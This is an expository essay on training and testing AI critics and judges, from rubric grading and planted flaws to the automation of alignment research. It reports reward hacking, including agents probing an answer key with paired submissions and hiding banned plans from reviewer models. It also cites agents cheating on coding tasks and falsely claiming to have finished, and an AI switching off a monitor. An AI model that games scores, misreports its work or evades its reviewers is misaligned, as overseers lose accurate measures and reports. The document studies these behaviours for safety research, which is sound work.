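A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. For the arithmetic paper, one criterion might be "compares the methods after equal training". A judge can mark this as met or not met in a minute, and can apply the same standard to every paper. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

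$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Using several separate criteria can make AI verdicts somewhat more accurate. When Kwok and colleagues had a model compare attempts at command-line tasks, it ranked 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs correctly using any one of three criteria, and 78.3% using all three.

But models can learn to satisfy a rubric without improving their work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions and used another model to grade its answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models then checked the grades. When the grader was weak, all three rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited early in training, and 65% later on. For example, the grader accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or that mentioned the right topic without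 making the required claim.

A stronger grader made fewer mistakes, and its error rate didn't rise during training, but the rubrics were still incomplete. After a model was given medical training with this grader, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The panel's verdicts may be wrong, but they depended heavily on whether it used the rubrics.

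Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Suppose a rubric gives nine points for including nine facts and one point for making no false claims. An answer with all nine facts and a dangerous false claim scores 90%, while an accurate answer with only six facts scores 70%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy some safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer. A research agent could likewise satisfy "discusses the limitations" by adding a paragraph of caveats to a bad experiment.

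*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two defences against this. One tries to repair defects in a rubric before training begins, and the other randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. But a rubric can't cover a flaw its writers didn't anticipate, and criteria such as "asks an important question" leave the judge with the original problem.

### An objection that resists every check

Suppose a paper tests whether an AI model will switch off a program that monitors it. In a simulated office, the model does so in 2% of trials, and the paper concludes that the model is fairly safe to use. A critic objects that the experiment is irrelevant to real-world safety, because the model might behave differently in a real office.

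| What the critic supplies | What the judge can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | The office was simulated, and the paper draws a conclusion about real ones | Whether the difference matters |
| Earlier cases | How well other simulations predicted real behaviour | Whether this simulation is similar enough |
| The key assumption | The paper assumes that the model behaves the same way in both settings | Whether it does |
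| A dated prediction | Whether anyone reports a real incident by next June | Whether incidents happened that nobody noticed |
| A new run | Whether the model behaves differently in a more realistic simulation | Whether it would behave differently again in a real office |
| A rubric | Whether a grader considers the experiment relevant | Whether the grader is right |

These checks can still be useful. If the rate rises from 2% to 20% in a more realistic simulation, the judge has good reason to distrust the paper's conclusion. If it stays at 2%, the objection is weaker, but the critic can still say the new simulation isn't realistic enough, and at some point the judge has to decide how realistic it needs to be.

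The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar problem. They could do all the engineering their research required, including hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. But one of the expert's main criticisms of the paper on personality traits was that it didn't make clear why those traits mattered. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't have answered this criticism.

### Which objections to check first

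A judge with limited time should consider how likely each objection is to be right, how much loss a check would prevent if it is, and how long the check would take. If the judge would otherwise ignore the objection, a reasonable way to rank the checks is by

$$\frac{pL}{t},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the objection is right, $L$ is the loss avoided if it is, and $t$ is the time needed. Suppose a company wants to use the results of four papers, and a critic has one objection to each.

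| Objection | Chance it is right | Loss avoided | Time to check | Expected saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table overstates the speed by 1% | 90% | $500 | 6 minutes | $4,500 |
| The gain comes from longer training | 40% | $50,000 | 5 hours | $4,000 |
| The test questions were in the training data | 10% | $80,000 | 2 hours | $4,000 |
| The method works only in English | 60% | $10,000 | 7 hours | $857 |

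With eight hours available, the company should check the first three, which takes 7.1 hours and saves an average of $28,450. If it instead started with the objections most likely to be right, it would check the table and the claim about English. That also takes 7.1 hours but saves only $6,450.

The ranking changes if a check might not give a clear answer. If the equal-length training run has only a 30% chance of working, its expected saving falls to $1,200 per hour. The company may then do better to spend five minutes looking for a graph of the old method's score over training first. If the score had stopped rising well before 10,000 steps, the objection is much less likely to be right, and the company can probably skip the run.

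If the company would otherwise believe the objection and reject the method, checking helps when the objection is wrong. The company should then replace $pL$ with $(1-p)G$, where $G$ is what it would lose by rejecting a good method.

The hardest number to estimate is usually $p$, since a judge who is considering a check doesn't yet know whether the critic is right. FactReview avoids estimating it by giving priority to a paper's core claims and, among equally important ones, to experiments that are ready to run. This accounts for importance and the effort a check takes, but the budget could go to confirming central claims that nobody has reason to doubt.

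### The risk of checkable trivia

If critics get credit only for objections that a judge can confirm, they may learn to focus on trivial ones. Suppose developers reward a critic for each objection that a judge confirms within ten minutes. Judges confirm 95% of its objections about typos. Its objections about training length are right 40% of the time, but judges can confirm only a fifth of the correct ones in that time, so the critic is rewarded for just 8% of them and would do better to look for typos.

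Giving more credit for serious flaws helps, but the difference has to be large enough. Saunders and colleagues had labelers grade flaws as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before, so a critical flaw would be worth eight minor ones. Even then, an objection about training length would earn 0.64 on average, and a typo 0.95. If developers instead based the reward on how much money each objection could save, the training-length objection would earn far more.

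Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment suggests this kind of drift can happen. During training, the share of rubric weight their model earned for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it earned for avoiding errors and other problems fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. But their model was writing answers, and a critic might respond differently.

A judge can also cause the problem by reading only the objections that come with proof. FactReview's detailed list puts demonstrated flaws before doubts that the authors might resolve, so a small error can appear above a potentially fatal doubt, but its report opens with a summary of the most important problems. A judge could similarly ask any critic to begin with its most serious objection, even if the judge cannot check it, and to say what evidence is missing.

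## How can critics be trained and tested when nobody can mark their work?

To train a critic to begin with its most serious objections, a developer has to reward objections that are both serious and true. A contractor marking the critique can check a reported bug by running the code, but may know no more than the critic about whether any distributor will accept the water-filter company's terms. Testing a critic is hard too, because someone has to know which of its objections were right.

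Researchers usually train and test critics on tasks where the judge doesn't know the answer but someone else does, such as an expert in the subject or the person who planted a flaw. They can also wait for later events to show the answer, or check whether a critique leads to better work.

### Planting flaws

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from bugs planted through a procedure that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. Contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

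The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from AI models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated whether each critique mentioned the bug and ranked the critiques by overall quality. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT's reward model. Contractors typically overrated their own descriptions but occasionally found a model's critique more helpful.

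To see how much the planted bugs mattered, the researchers also trained critics using only critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse, both on planted bugs and on ChatGPT's own bugs. However, GPT-4 rather than people scored this comparison, and training at a larger scale might have changed the result. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned from less consistent ratings, because contractors agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to look for. Contractors would probably disagree even more about critiques of strategic advice.

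A critic could also do well by learning what altered code looks like. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, so the planted bugs left no obvious signs of tampering, although larger models did better.

Planted bugs still differ from natural ones. The researchers found that planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than bugs contractors had already caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. During training, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A hypothetical critic that catches 80% of logic errors and 20% of security holes would catch 74% of planted bugs if 90% of them were logic errors and the rest were security holes. It would catch only 44% of natural bugs if 40% of those were logic errors.

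The natural bugs were not a representative sample either, because the test included only those that a person had noticed. But some of what CriticGPT learned did carry over to them. It caught more of these bugs, with fewer false alarms, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

People can only plant flaws they know are flaws. Someone can put a wrong total in the water-filter plan, but they can't plant terms that every distributor will refuse, because they don't know which terms those are.

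Researchers can run an experiment and hide part of it to plant some flaws that a judge can't check. For example, a researcher could train models with the old and new arithmetic methods for 15,000 steps each and find no difference between them. The researcher could then write a paper that compares 15,000 steps of the new method with only 10,000 of the old. The researcher knows that longer training explains the gain, but a judge who has only the paper can't confirm it. The disadvantage is that each flaw of this kind requires a full experiment.

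### Using experts to mark the critic

Experts can sometimes supply an answer that less knowledgeable judges can't, so an experiment can have non-experts judge work with an AI model's help and then have experts mark their verdicts. Researchers call this *sandwiching*, a term from Cotra (2021), because the model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. In an early example, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered more accurately than the model alone or people without it.

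*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for such experiments, covering medicine, science and mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. Each contains long answers or arguments, most of which experts checked for errors. The researchers have used the datasets to test how well AI models find the flaws, but not yet to test whether critiques help non-experts.

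The models had to decide whether each answer was flawed and then explain what was wrong with it. Another model compared these explanations with the recorded flaws. The table shows, for some of the tests, the share of flaws that the best model identified correctly.

| Material | Where the flaws came from | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4 made the mistakes by itself | 80.4% | 34.4% for one clinician |
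| Graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts revised most of them | 69.1% | 78.5% for o3 when it also saw the correct solution |
| University mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted errors, and the researchers reviewed them | 87.4% | 90.5% for o3 when it also saw the correct solution |
| Arguments about surgery | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers | 81.9% | 84.6% for a majority of three clinicians |
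| Arguments about Lojban grammar | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers | 86.6% | 86.7% for one expert |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasons | GPT-4 wrote the arguments | 40.1% | 26.4% for human programmers |

Some models were much better at noticing a flaw than at explaining it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error. A test that scores only the verdict would not show this difference.

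The last row is closest to the problem of marking critiques. The models had to find what was wrong with an argument whose conclusion was correct, such as a critique that rightly rejects a buggy program but cites a bug that isn't there. Even the best model explained fewer than half of these mistakes. The programmers did worse, and they disagreed with each other so often that the recorded explanations may not be a reliable standard.

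Experts also disagreed about the surgical arguments. In a longer 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues report that both medical reviewers objected to 598 sentences, while only one objected to another 479. The reviewers therefore disagreed about 44% of the sentences that drew an objection. The researchers left these disputed sentences out of their tests.

They made a similar choice with the medical exam questions, which they had selected to be hard for GPT-4. Two clinicians answered each question, typically taking about half an hour. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so the researchers excluded those questions from the results. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it removes many of the questions experts find hardest, which are probably the most similar to work whose flaws nobody can check.

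On several of these tasks, the best models already match or beat a single expert, so one expert may no longer know enough to mark their work. Researchers can use a panel of experts instead, or replace the non-expert with a weaker AI model and keep the recorded answers as the standard. Recchia and colleagues suggest the second approach. It is cheaper, but a weak model might accept different false objections than people would.

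Sandwiching can show whether critiques help people who know less than an expert. It gives weaker evidence about questions that experts can't answer either. A critique might help a layperson judge a diagnosis by mentioning a fact that every doctor knows, but there may be no such fact for the distributor's decision in year two.

### Waiting for the answer

Some objections that nobody can confirm today will be easy to confirm in two years. Researchers can therefore give a critic old work whose outcome is now known, provided the model's training data ends before that outcome. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on finished research problems in this way. They also suggest giving an agent the notes, drafts and code from a completed project and seeing how well it can continue the work.

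This would also allow developers to train critics on objections that make predictions. Suppose a critic gives a probability $p$ that a result will fail when someone repeats the experiment. Let $o$ be 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The developer can then give the critic the penalty

$$(p-o)^2.$$

If the true chance of failure is 30%, a critic that gives 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that exaggerates and gives 90% averages 0.57. The developer can therefore penalize exaggeration without anyone having to judge the objection when the critic makes it.

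But the penalty doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. A critic might object that an experiment used too few patients, and the result might later fail because of a faulty measuring device. The critic would have predicted the failure correctly even though its objection may have been wrong. To reward the objection itself, the developer needs a later study that tested the sample size separately.

Records of finished projects have gaps too. If a team had to choose between two experiments and ran only the first, nobody knows what the second would have found, so the record can't show whether a critic that recommended it was right. Research that ended with a clear answer may also have been easier to settle than research that didn't, so a critic's score on finished projects could overstate its ability.

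These tests also become less reliable over time, because newer models may have seen the results in training. A model that can search the web may also find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs for some experiments, which provides more test cases because more research has finished since those cutoffs. But results from weaker models may not hold for the stronger ones developers want to use.

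### Rewarding critiques that improve the work

A developer can test a critique without marking it by giving it to the model that wrote the original answer and checking whether the revised answer is better. *CriticEval* (2024) supports the basic idea. In its tests, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 50.5 for its corrections on tasks with objective answers when people wrote the feedback, and 10.3 when it used its own. On more subjective tasks, it scored 7.5 with human feedback and 5.8 with its own.

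Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic this way on programming problems. The critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and another model revised the program once for each critique. The critic's reward $R$ was 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. To compare the critiques, the researchers calculated

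$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward for that program's critiques and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If one critique in four leads to a working program, that critique gets a positive score and the other three get negative ones. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

On a set of hard programming problems, 7.9% of the original programs passed. One round of criticism from the untrained critic raised this to 8.4%, and one round from the trained critic raised it to 11.8%. Most of the difference came from fixing more programs. Revisions based on the trained critic's advice turned 4.7% of all the programs from failing to passing, compared with 2.3% for the untrained critic. The rest came from breaking fewer programs that already worked, about one in nine compared with nearly a quarter for revisions based on the untrained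 critic's advice.

The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, which was better at these problems than the model the critic had trained with. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0%. On another set of programming problems, however, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

Rewarding critics for correcting an answer can catch mistakes that testing only their verdicts misses. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques that an earlier benchmark had counted as good because they correctly said whether an answer was right. About a third of these critiques were poor. Tang and colleagues therefore scored critics by whether they could also correct the answer. But a model can do that by ignoring the original answer and solving the problem again, so the researchers adjusted their instructions and added a check to discourage this.

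The reviser's ability also affects the score. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave the same critiques of written work to smaller and larger revising models, and the larger ones improved the work more. When they kept the reviser the same and used larger critics, an AI judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revisions hardly improved on average.

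The quality of a revision therefore doesn't prove whether the critique was good. The reviser may fix something that the critic never mentioned. Or the critic may correctly point out that the water-filter plan depends on a market that doesn't exist, which rewriting can't fix. Averaging over several revisions can reduce the effect of luck. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) used five revisions to estimate how useful each critique was, but acknowledges that five may not have been enough. Averaging wouldn't help when the critique identifies a nonexistent market, because all five revisions would fail.

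Kim and colleagues tried to give credit more accurately by having an AI judge read the original work, the critique and the revision. The judge scored whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that part of the work improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained with these scores was more useful than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters. It also did better than critics rewarded only for the quality of their critiques or only for that of the revisions.

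This test used creative writing and research reports, which are closer to strategic advice than programming is. But an AI model decided which weaknesses were real, and AI models also scored at least two of the three final tests. Suppose the water-filter company responds to the critic's objection by offering distributors a higher commission. The judge can check that the plan now addresses the objection, but not whether distributors would have accepted the original terms. If they would have, the critic has earned a reward for a false objection that led the company to give away money.

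### Training on checkable tasks and hoping the skill transfers

Developers could avoid marking objections to research and plans by training critics on mathematics and code, then using them on other work. This could succeed if criticism depends on general skills, such as noticing an unstated assumption or admitting uncertainty. People can learn to find gaps in mathematical proofs and then notice similar gaps in a legal argument. But the skills could also fail to transfer. A critic trained on code may learn to expect a test that settles every question, which would mislead it when it reviews a five-year plan.

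Some evidence suggests that critics' training transfers to other kinds of work. CriticGPT, which was trained on code, found problems in "flawless" answers that were mostly not code. The critic trained by Xie and colleagues chose the better of two answers 64.3% of the time on a test that included general knowledge and reasoning, where guessing would score 50%. But it may have had much of that ability before its training.

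*Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a model both to write code and to judge other code. The model then scored 6.1 points higher on logic puzzles than before training, and 4.0 points higher than a model that had practised only writing code. Practising only criticism worked less well than practising only writing code. The study measured how well the model solved puzzles, so it doesn't show whether the model's objections to other people's work improved.

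*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) tested criticism more directly. The researchers trained critics on a task that involved finding information to answer questions, then had them advise AI agents on unfamiliar tasks. One critic raised an agent's success rate in simulated retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%, though a different model did even better there without this training. In another case, a trained critic lowered an agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. The researchers discovered this harm because every task had an outcome they could check.

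Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small model on different questions and with different rewards, then tested them on mathematics and open-ended conversation. Training on mathematics, with a program to check the answers, raised the model's win rate in one conversation test from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversations, with a reward model based on human preferences, raised it to 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers reached only 30.3%, so more training of this kind may not close the gap.

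Transfer in the other direction worked better. The model trained on conversations did almost as well on a standard mathematics test as the one trained on mathematics. But the conversation results partly reflect how the researchers measured quality, because another AI model judged the conversations and may have given high scores to the same features as the reward model. The study also tested answers, not critiques, so it is only indirect evidence about critics.

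Bowkis and colleagues argue that success on other tasks can't establish that a skill has transferred to the task that matters. They distinguish this *true task* from a *training proxy*, an easier task used for training. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The trained model could become very good at predicting those results even if the tests don't measure honesty well. Without a way to judge the experiments it designs, nobody can directly measure whether its skill transferred.

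They also doubt that AI models' good writing shows that skills spread from checkable tasks to fuzzy ones. The models may instead have learned to write from human feedback on writing.

Indirect evidence can still be useful despite this argument. Developers could train a critic on code and test it on subjects where the answer takes an hour, a week or a year to find. If it did equally well on all of them, developers would have more reason to trust it on a question that will take ten years to answer. If its performance fell as the answers took longer to find, that would be a warning. But questions that nobody will ever settle might differ from all the test questions in a way that affects the critic's performance. Bowkis and colleagues therefore see two ways forward: developing a theory good enough to predict when skills will transfer, or finding better ways to judge the true task.

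None of these experiments measured whether training on mathematics or code makes a critic's objections to research or strategy more accurate when the judge can't confirm them.

### An experiment on objections that judges can't check

Researchers could test this by paying for the answers. Suppose they collect 200 new AI papers that each claim a method works better but leave out an important control. They pay a laboratory to run the missing controls and keep the results secret, so that no AI model can have seen them. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that 100 of the claims hold up and 100 fail. The experiment wouldn't cover disputes about values, or about whether a simulated office is realistic enough, because no laboratory could settle them.

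Before the main experiment, a separate group of specialists would search each paper for anything that settles the question, such as a graph in the appendix. The researchers would exclude any paper where the specialists found such evidence. The judges would have research experience in AI but no special knowledge of the paper's topic. They would have an hour per paper and couldn't run experiments. Each would give the probability that the claim holds up, after seeing one of the following, chosen at random.

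| Group | What judges see |
|---|---|
| No help | The paper |
| Reminder | The paper and a sentence naming the missing control |
| Verdict | The paper and the critic's probability that the claim will hold up |
| Critique | The paper, the same probability and a one-round critique |

Comparing the last two groups would show whether the critic's reasons add anything to its verdict. The reminder group would show whether people need an AI critique or only someone to point out what is missing. To test whether training on mathematics and code transfers to this work, half of the verdicts and critiques could come from a critic trained only on those subjects, and the other half from the same model before that training.

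The outcome would be the average squared error of the judges' probabilities, the same formula as the critic's penalty. Critiques can't improve this measure just by making judges more pessimistic about every paper. Suppose half the papers' claims are true, and the judges start by giving each claim a 60% chance of being true. If the critiques lower this to 40% for every claim, the judges' error on the false claims falls from 0.36 to 0.16, but their error on the true claims rises from 0.16 to 0.36, so the average stays at 0.26.

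The result would count against one-round critiques if the critique group did no better than the verdict group and the test included enough papers to rule out a useful improvement. Judges could then skip the critique and read only the probability. If the critique group did worse than the group with no help, the critiques would be misleading, even if the judges found them convincing.

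## Can critiques support the automation of alignment research?

Judges may soon have many more AI papers to assess, because some AI developers want AI systems to take over much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. These systems would help decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to use, so an unnoticed error could lead to the release of a dangerous one.

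Carlsmith argues that people need AI help with alignment research, because safety research may not keep up if AI systems speed up the work of making AI more capable while safety still depends on a small number of slow humans. His immediate goal is an AI system that does alignment research safely at the level of the best human experts. Judging its work would be more like assessing a colleague's work than judging a superintelligence.

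### How much of the work needs judgment?

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, those tasks are a poor test of critiques, because a written objection can't help much when reasoning about the question doesn't.

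Leike considers automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task but thinks people can automate much of it by making progress measurable. For example, one AI model can put a second in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third scores how badly the second behaves. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. In other areas, researchers could write a rubric, let AI agents optimise their work against it, and revise the rubric until it is hard to cheat.

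He also says that decisions requiring research taste, such as which idea to pursue, take up a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research. Suppose these decisions take 5 days of a 100-day project, and AI agents do everything else 100 times faster. The project then takes about 6 days, even if people still make all those decisions.

But a decision that takes little time can determine whether the rest of the work is worth anything. A team might choose a bad measure of honesty in an afternoon and then spend months improving scores on it. People would also have to make such decisions about 17 times as often, since projects would finish that much faster.

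Leike suggests that agents could compensate for poor taste by trying many ideas, including ones an expert would skip, and having people filter the findings. Agents could also replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose lucky results, but it would not reveal a bad measure of honesty, which would give the same misleading result every time.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

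Two Anthropic studies from 2026 support Leike's claim that AI agents can do alignment research when its success is measurable. Leike is a co-author of the first, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The score was the performance gap recovered,

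$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w},$$

where $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and $c$ is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000.

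In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents' score was based on how far they closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one on several benchmarks. The results were combined with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

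| Task | Result | What determined the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision on chat preferences | PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for people | Recorded answers |
| The best method, moved to mathematics and code | PGR of 0.94 and 0.47 | Recorded answers |
| One of the top methods, tried in training Claude Sonnet 4 | No significant improvement | A held-out evaluation |
| Ten alignment failures in small models | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | Benchmarks, some of them graded by an AI model |
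| The ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% of the gap closed, compared with 72% for the released model | An AI auditor and an AI judge |

The August methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers did worse, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150.

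People still made important judgments in both studies, mainly when they designed the measures. In August, they chose the benchmarks, inspected samples from each, and decided how much damage to a model's other abilities to tolerate. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. All ten still passed the resulting check, because the test was too small to distinguish losses of that size from chance.

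Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the April problem was unusually well suited to automation, and that the results don't mean that AI models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended questions, with no score to optimise, and experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

### Criticising the measure

The April agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model. Others ran code to see whether it worked instead of training a model to judge it. Agents even extracted correct answers from the scoring system by submitting two sets of predictions that differed on one question and seeing which scored higher.

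None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but most would have been easy to confirm if a critic had suggested them. For example, a researcher with the answer key can quickly count how often the most common answer is right. So if researchers make progress measurable, as Leike proposes, a one-round critique might help most before the agents start work. The critic could list ways to get a high score without making real progress, and a person or another agent could then try each one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

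One of the methods that people tuned was critic training, in which the strong model learned to write critiques that helped the weak model judge answers. On chat preferences, it scored no better than 0.23, the best human-tuned result. This is weak evidence about current critics, because the strong model had only 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion.

Chen and colleagues used AI reviewers to enforce rules. Before each training run, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked that the agent's code didn't use benchmark data, imitate a frontier model or generate data with a larger model. Another checked that the code matched the agent's written description. These reviewers could reject a method by pointing to a line of code, so their objections were about as easy to check as a critique can be.

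Claude also searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods. In eight of these cases, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer, but none of those methods reached the top three. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their reasoning. But copies of the same model did the research, reviewed it and looked for cheating, so they may all have overlooked the same things.

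An objection to the measure can also be impossible to confirm. One reader of Leike's essay argued that researchers can calculate PGR but that it misses the hard part of supervising a superhuman system. Checking the code or the scores wouldn't settle whether the reader is right.

### Judgment calls throughout the work

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised a related problem in the comments under Leike's essay. Even an agent with a clear task makes dozens of small judgment calls, such as what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. Leike's remedies seem to assume that people can find and check these judgments, but Pfau thinks there are too many of them, spread throughout the project.

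Leike replied that most of these calls probably don't matter much. That may be true, but small risks can add up. Suppose a project involves 40 calls, each with a 1% chance of an error that would change the conclusion. The chance of at least one such error is 33%. If a critic's short list of doubtful calls includes 60% of such errors, and the judge can confirm and fix every one on the list, the chance falls to about 15%. A critic could help by telling the judge where to look, if the judge can recognise the errors.

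Pfau also argued that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model, or a few similar models, do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake. Leike agreed that this was a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. If they noticed shared errors, they could change the agents' instructions, but this would not help with errors that people cannot notice.

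Pfau's other worry was that human examples will become a weaker guide as models move beyond what people can do. Leike answered that a human-level automated researcher doesn't have to go far beyond those examples, and that developers can collect examples from human alignment researchers. He said it wasn't very clear how to go much further, but that the automated researcher could work on that.

Pfau responded that agents may produce many papers' worth of research in a week and develop a sense of what is promising that they can't explain. People would then have to trust that sense or give up much of the speed. A critic with the same instincts might correctly reject a project but be unable to give a reason that a judge could assess. This would be a form of the discriminator-critique gap that is hard to measure.

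### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues expect human feedback to change which errors agents make. Training on that feedback teaches an agent to avoid the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Suppose an agent makes 50 coding errors and 50 interpretation errors a month. Reviewers catch 90% of the coding errors and 20% of the interpretation errors, so they find 55 errors and miss 45. After training, the agent makes 10 coding errors and 45 interpretation errors. Reviewers now find 18 and miss 37. The number of missed errors has fallen by less than a fifth, although the two-thirds fall in the number found makes the improvement look much larger.

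Critiques could help if they made errors of interpretation easier to recognise. If reviewers with critiques caught 60% of these errors, they would miss 19 instead of 37. But if developers reward the critic for objections that reviewers already find convincing, it may learn to concentrate on coding errors too.

People may miss some errors because no human researcher would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human reviewer might not look at the file name, but could confirm the problem immediately if a critic mentioned it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some future arguments to rely on concepts that people can't follow, and a critique of such an argument might be just as hard to understand.

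So far this is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. They acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Training could also remove so many errors that the research becomes more reliable overall, even if a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to find.

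### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can still combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that AI agents have written ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If this theory doesn't fit the new system, all ten papers could be misleading for the same reason.

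They don't give numbers, but an example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper describes a different test. A system that isn't scheming always passes. If the shared theory is right, a scheming system has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. The judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every test.

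The system passes all ten tests. A judge who allows for the 10% doubt in each paper separately would calculate the chance of this result from a scheming system as

$$(0.9\times0.5+0.1)^{10}\approx0.0025.$$

But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct figure is

$$0.9\times0.5^{10}+0.1\approx0.101.$$

The table shows the resulting chance that the system is scheming.

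| How the judge treats the theory | After one paper | After ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly right | 11.1% | 0.02% |
| 10% chance of being wrong, separately for each paper | 12.1% | 0.06% |
| 10% chance of being wrong, for all papers together | 12.1% | 2.5% |

The judge who treats the doubts as separate underestimates the risk by a factor of about 39. More papers of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the risk never falls below 2.4% no matter how many tests the system passes.

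A critic that reviews the papers one at a time could miss this even if it mentions the theory in each review. In a single paper, the doubt raises the chance of scheming from 11.1% to 12.1%, so the judge could reasonably call the objection minor. After ten papers, the same doubt raises the chance from 0.02% to 2.5%, about a hundredfold. No single paper contains an error for the critic to report, because each states its own uncertainty correctly.

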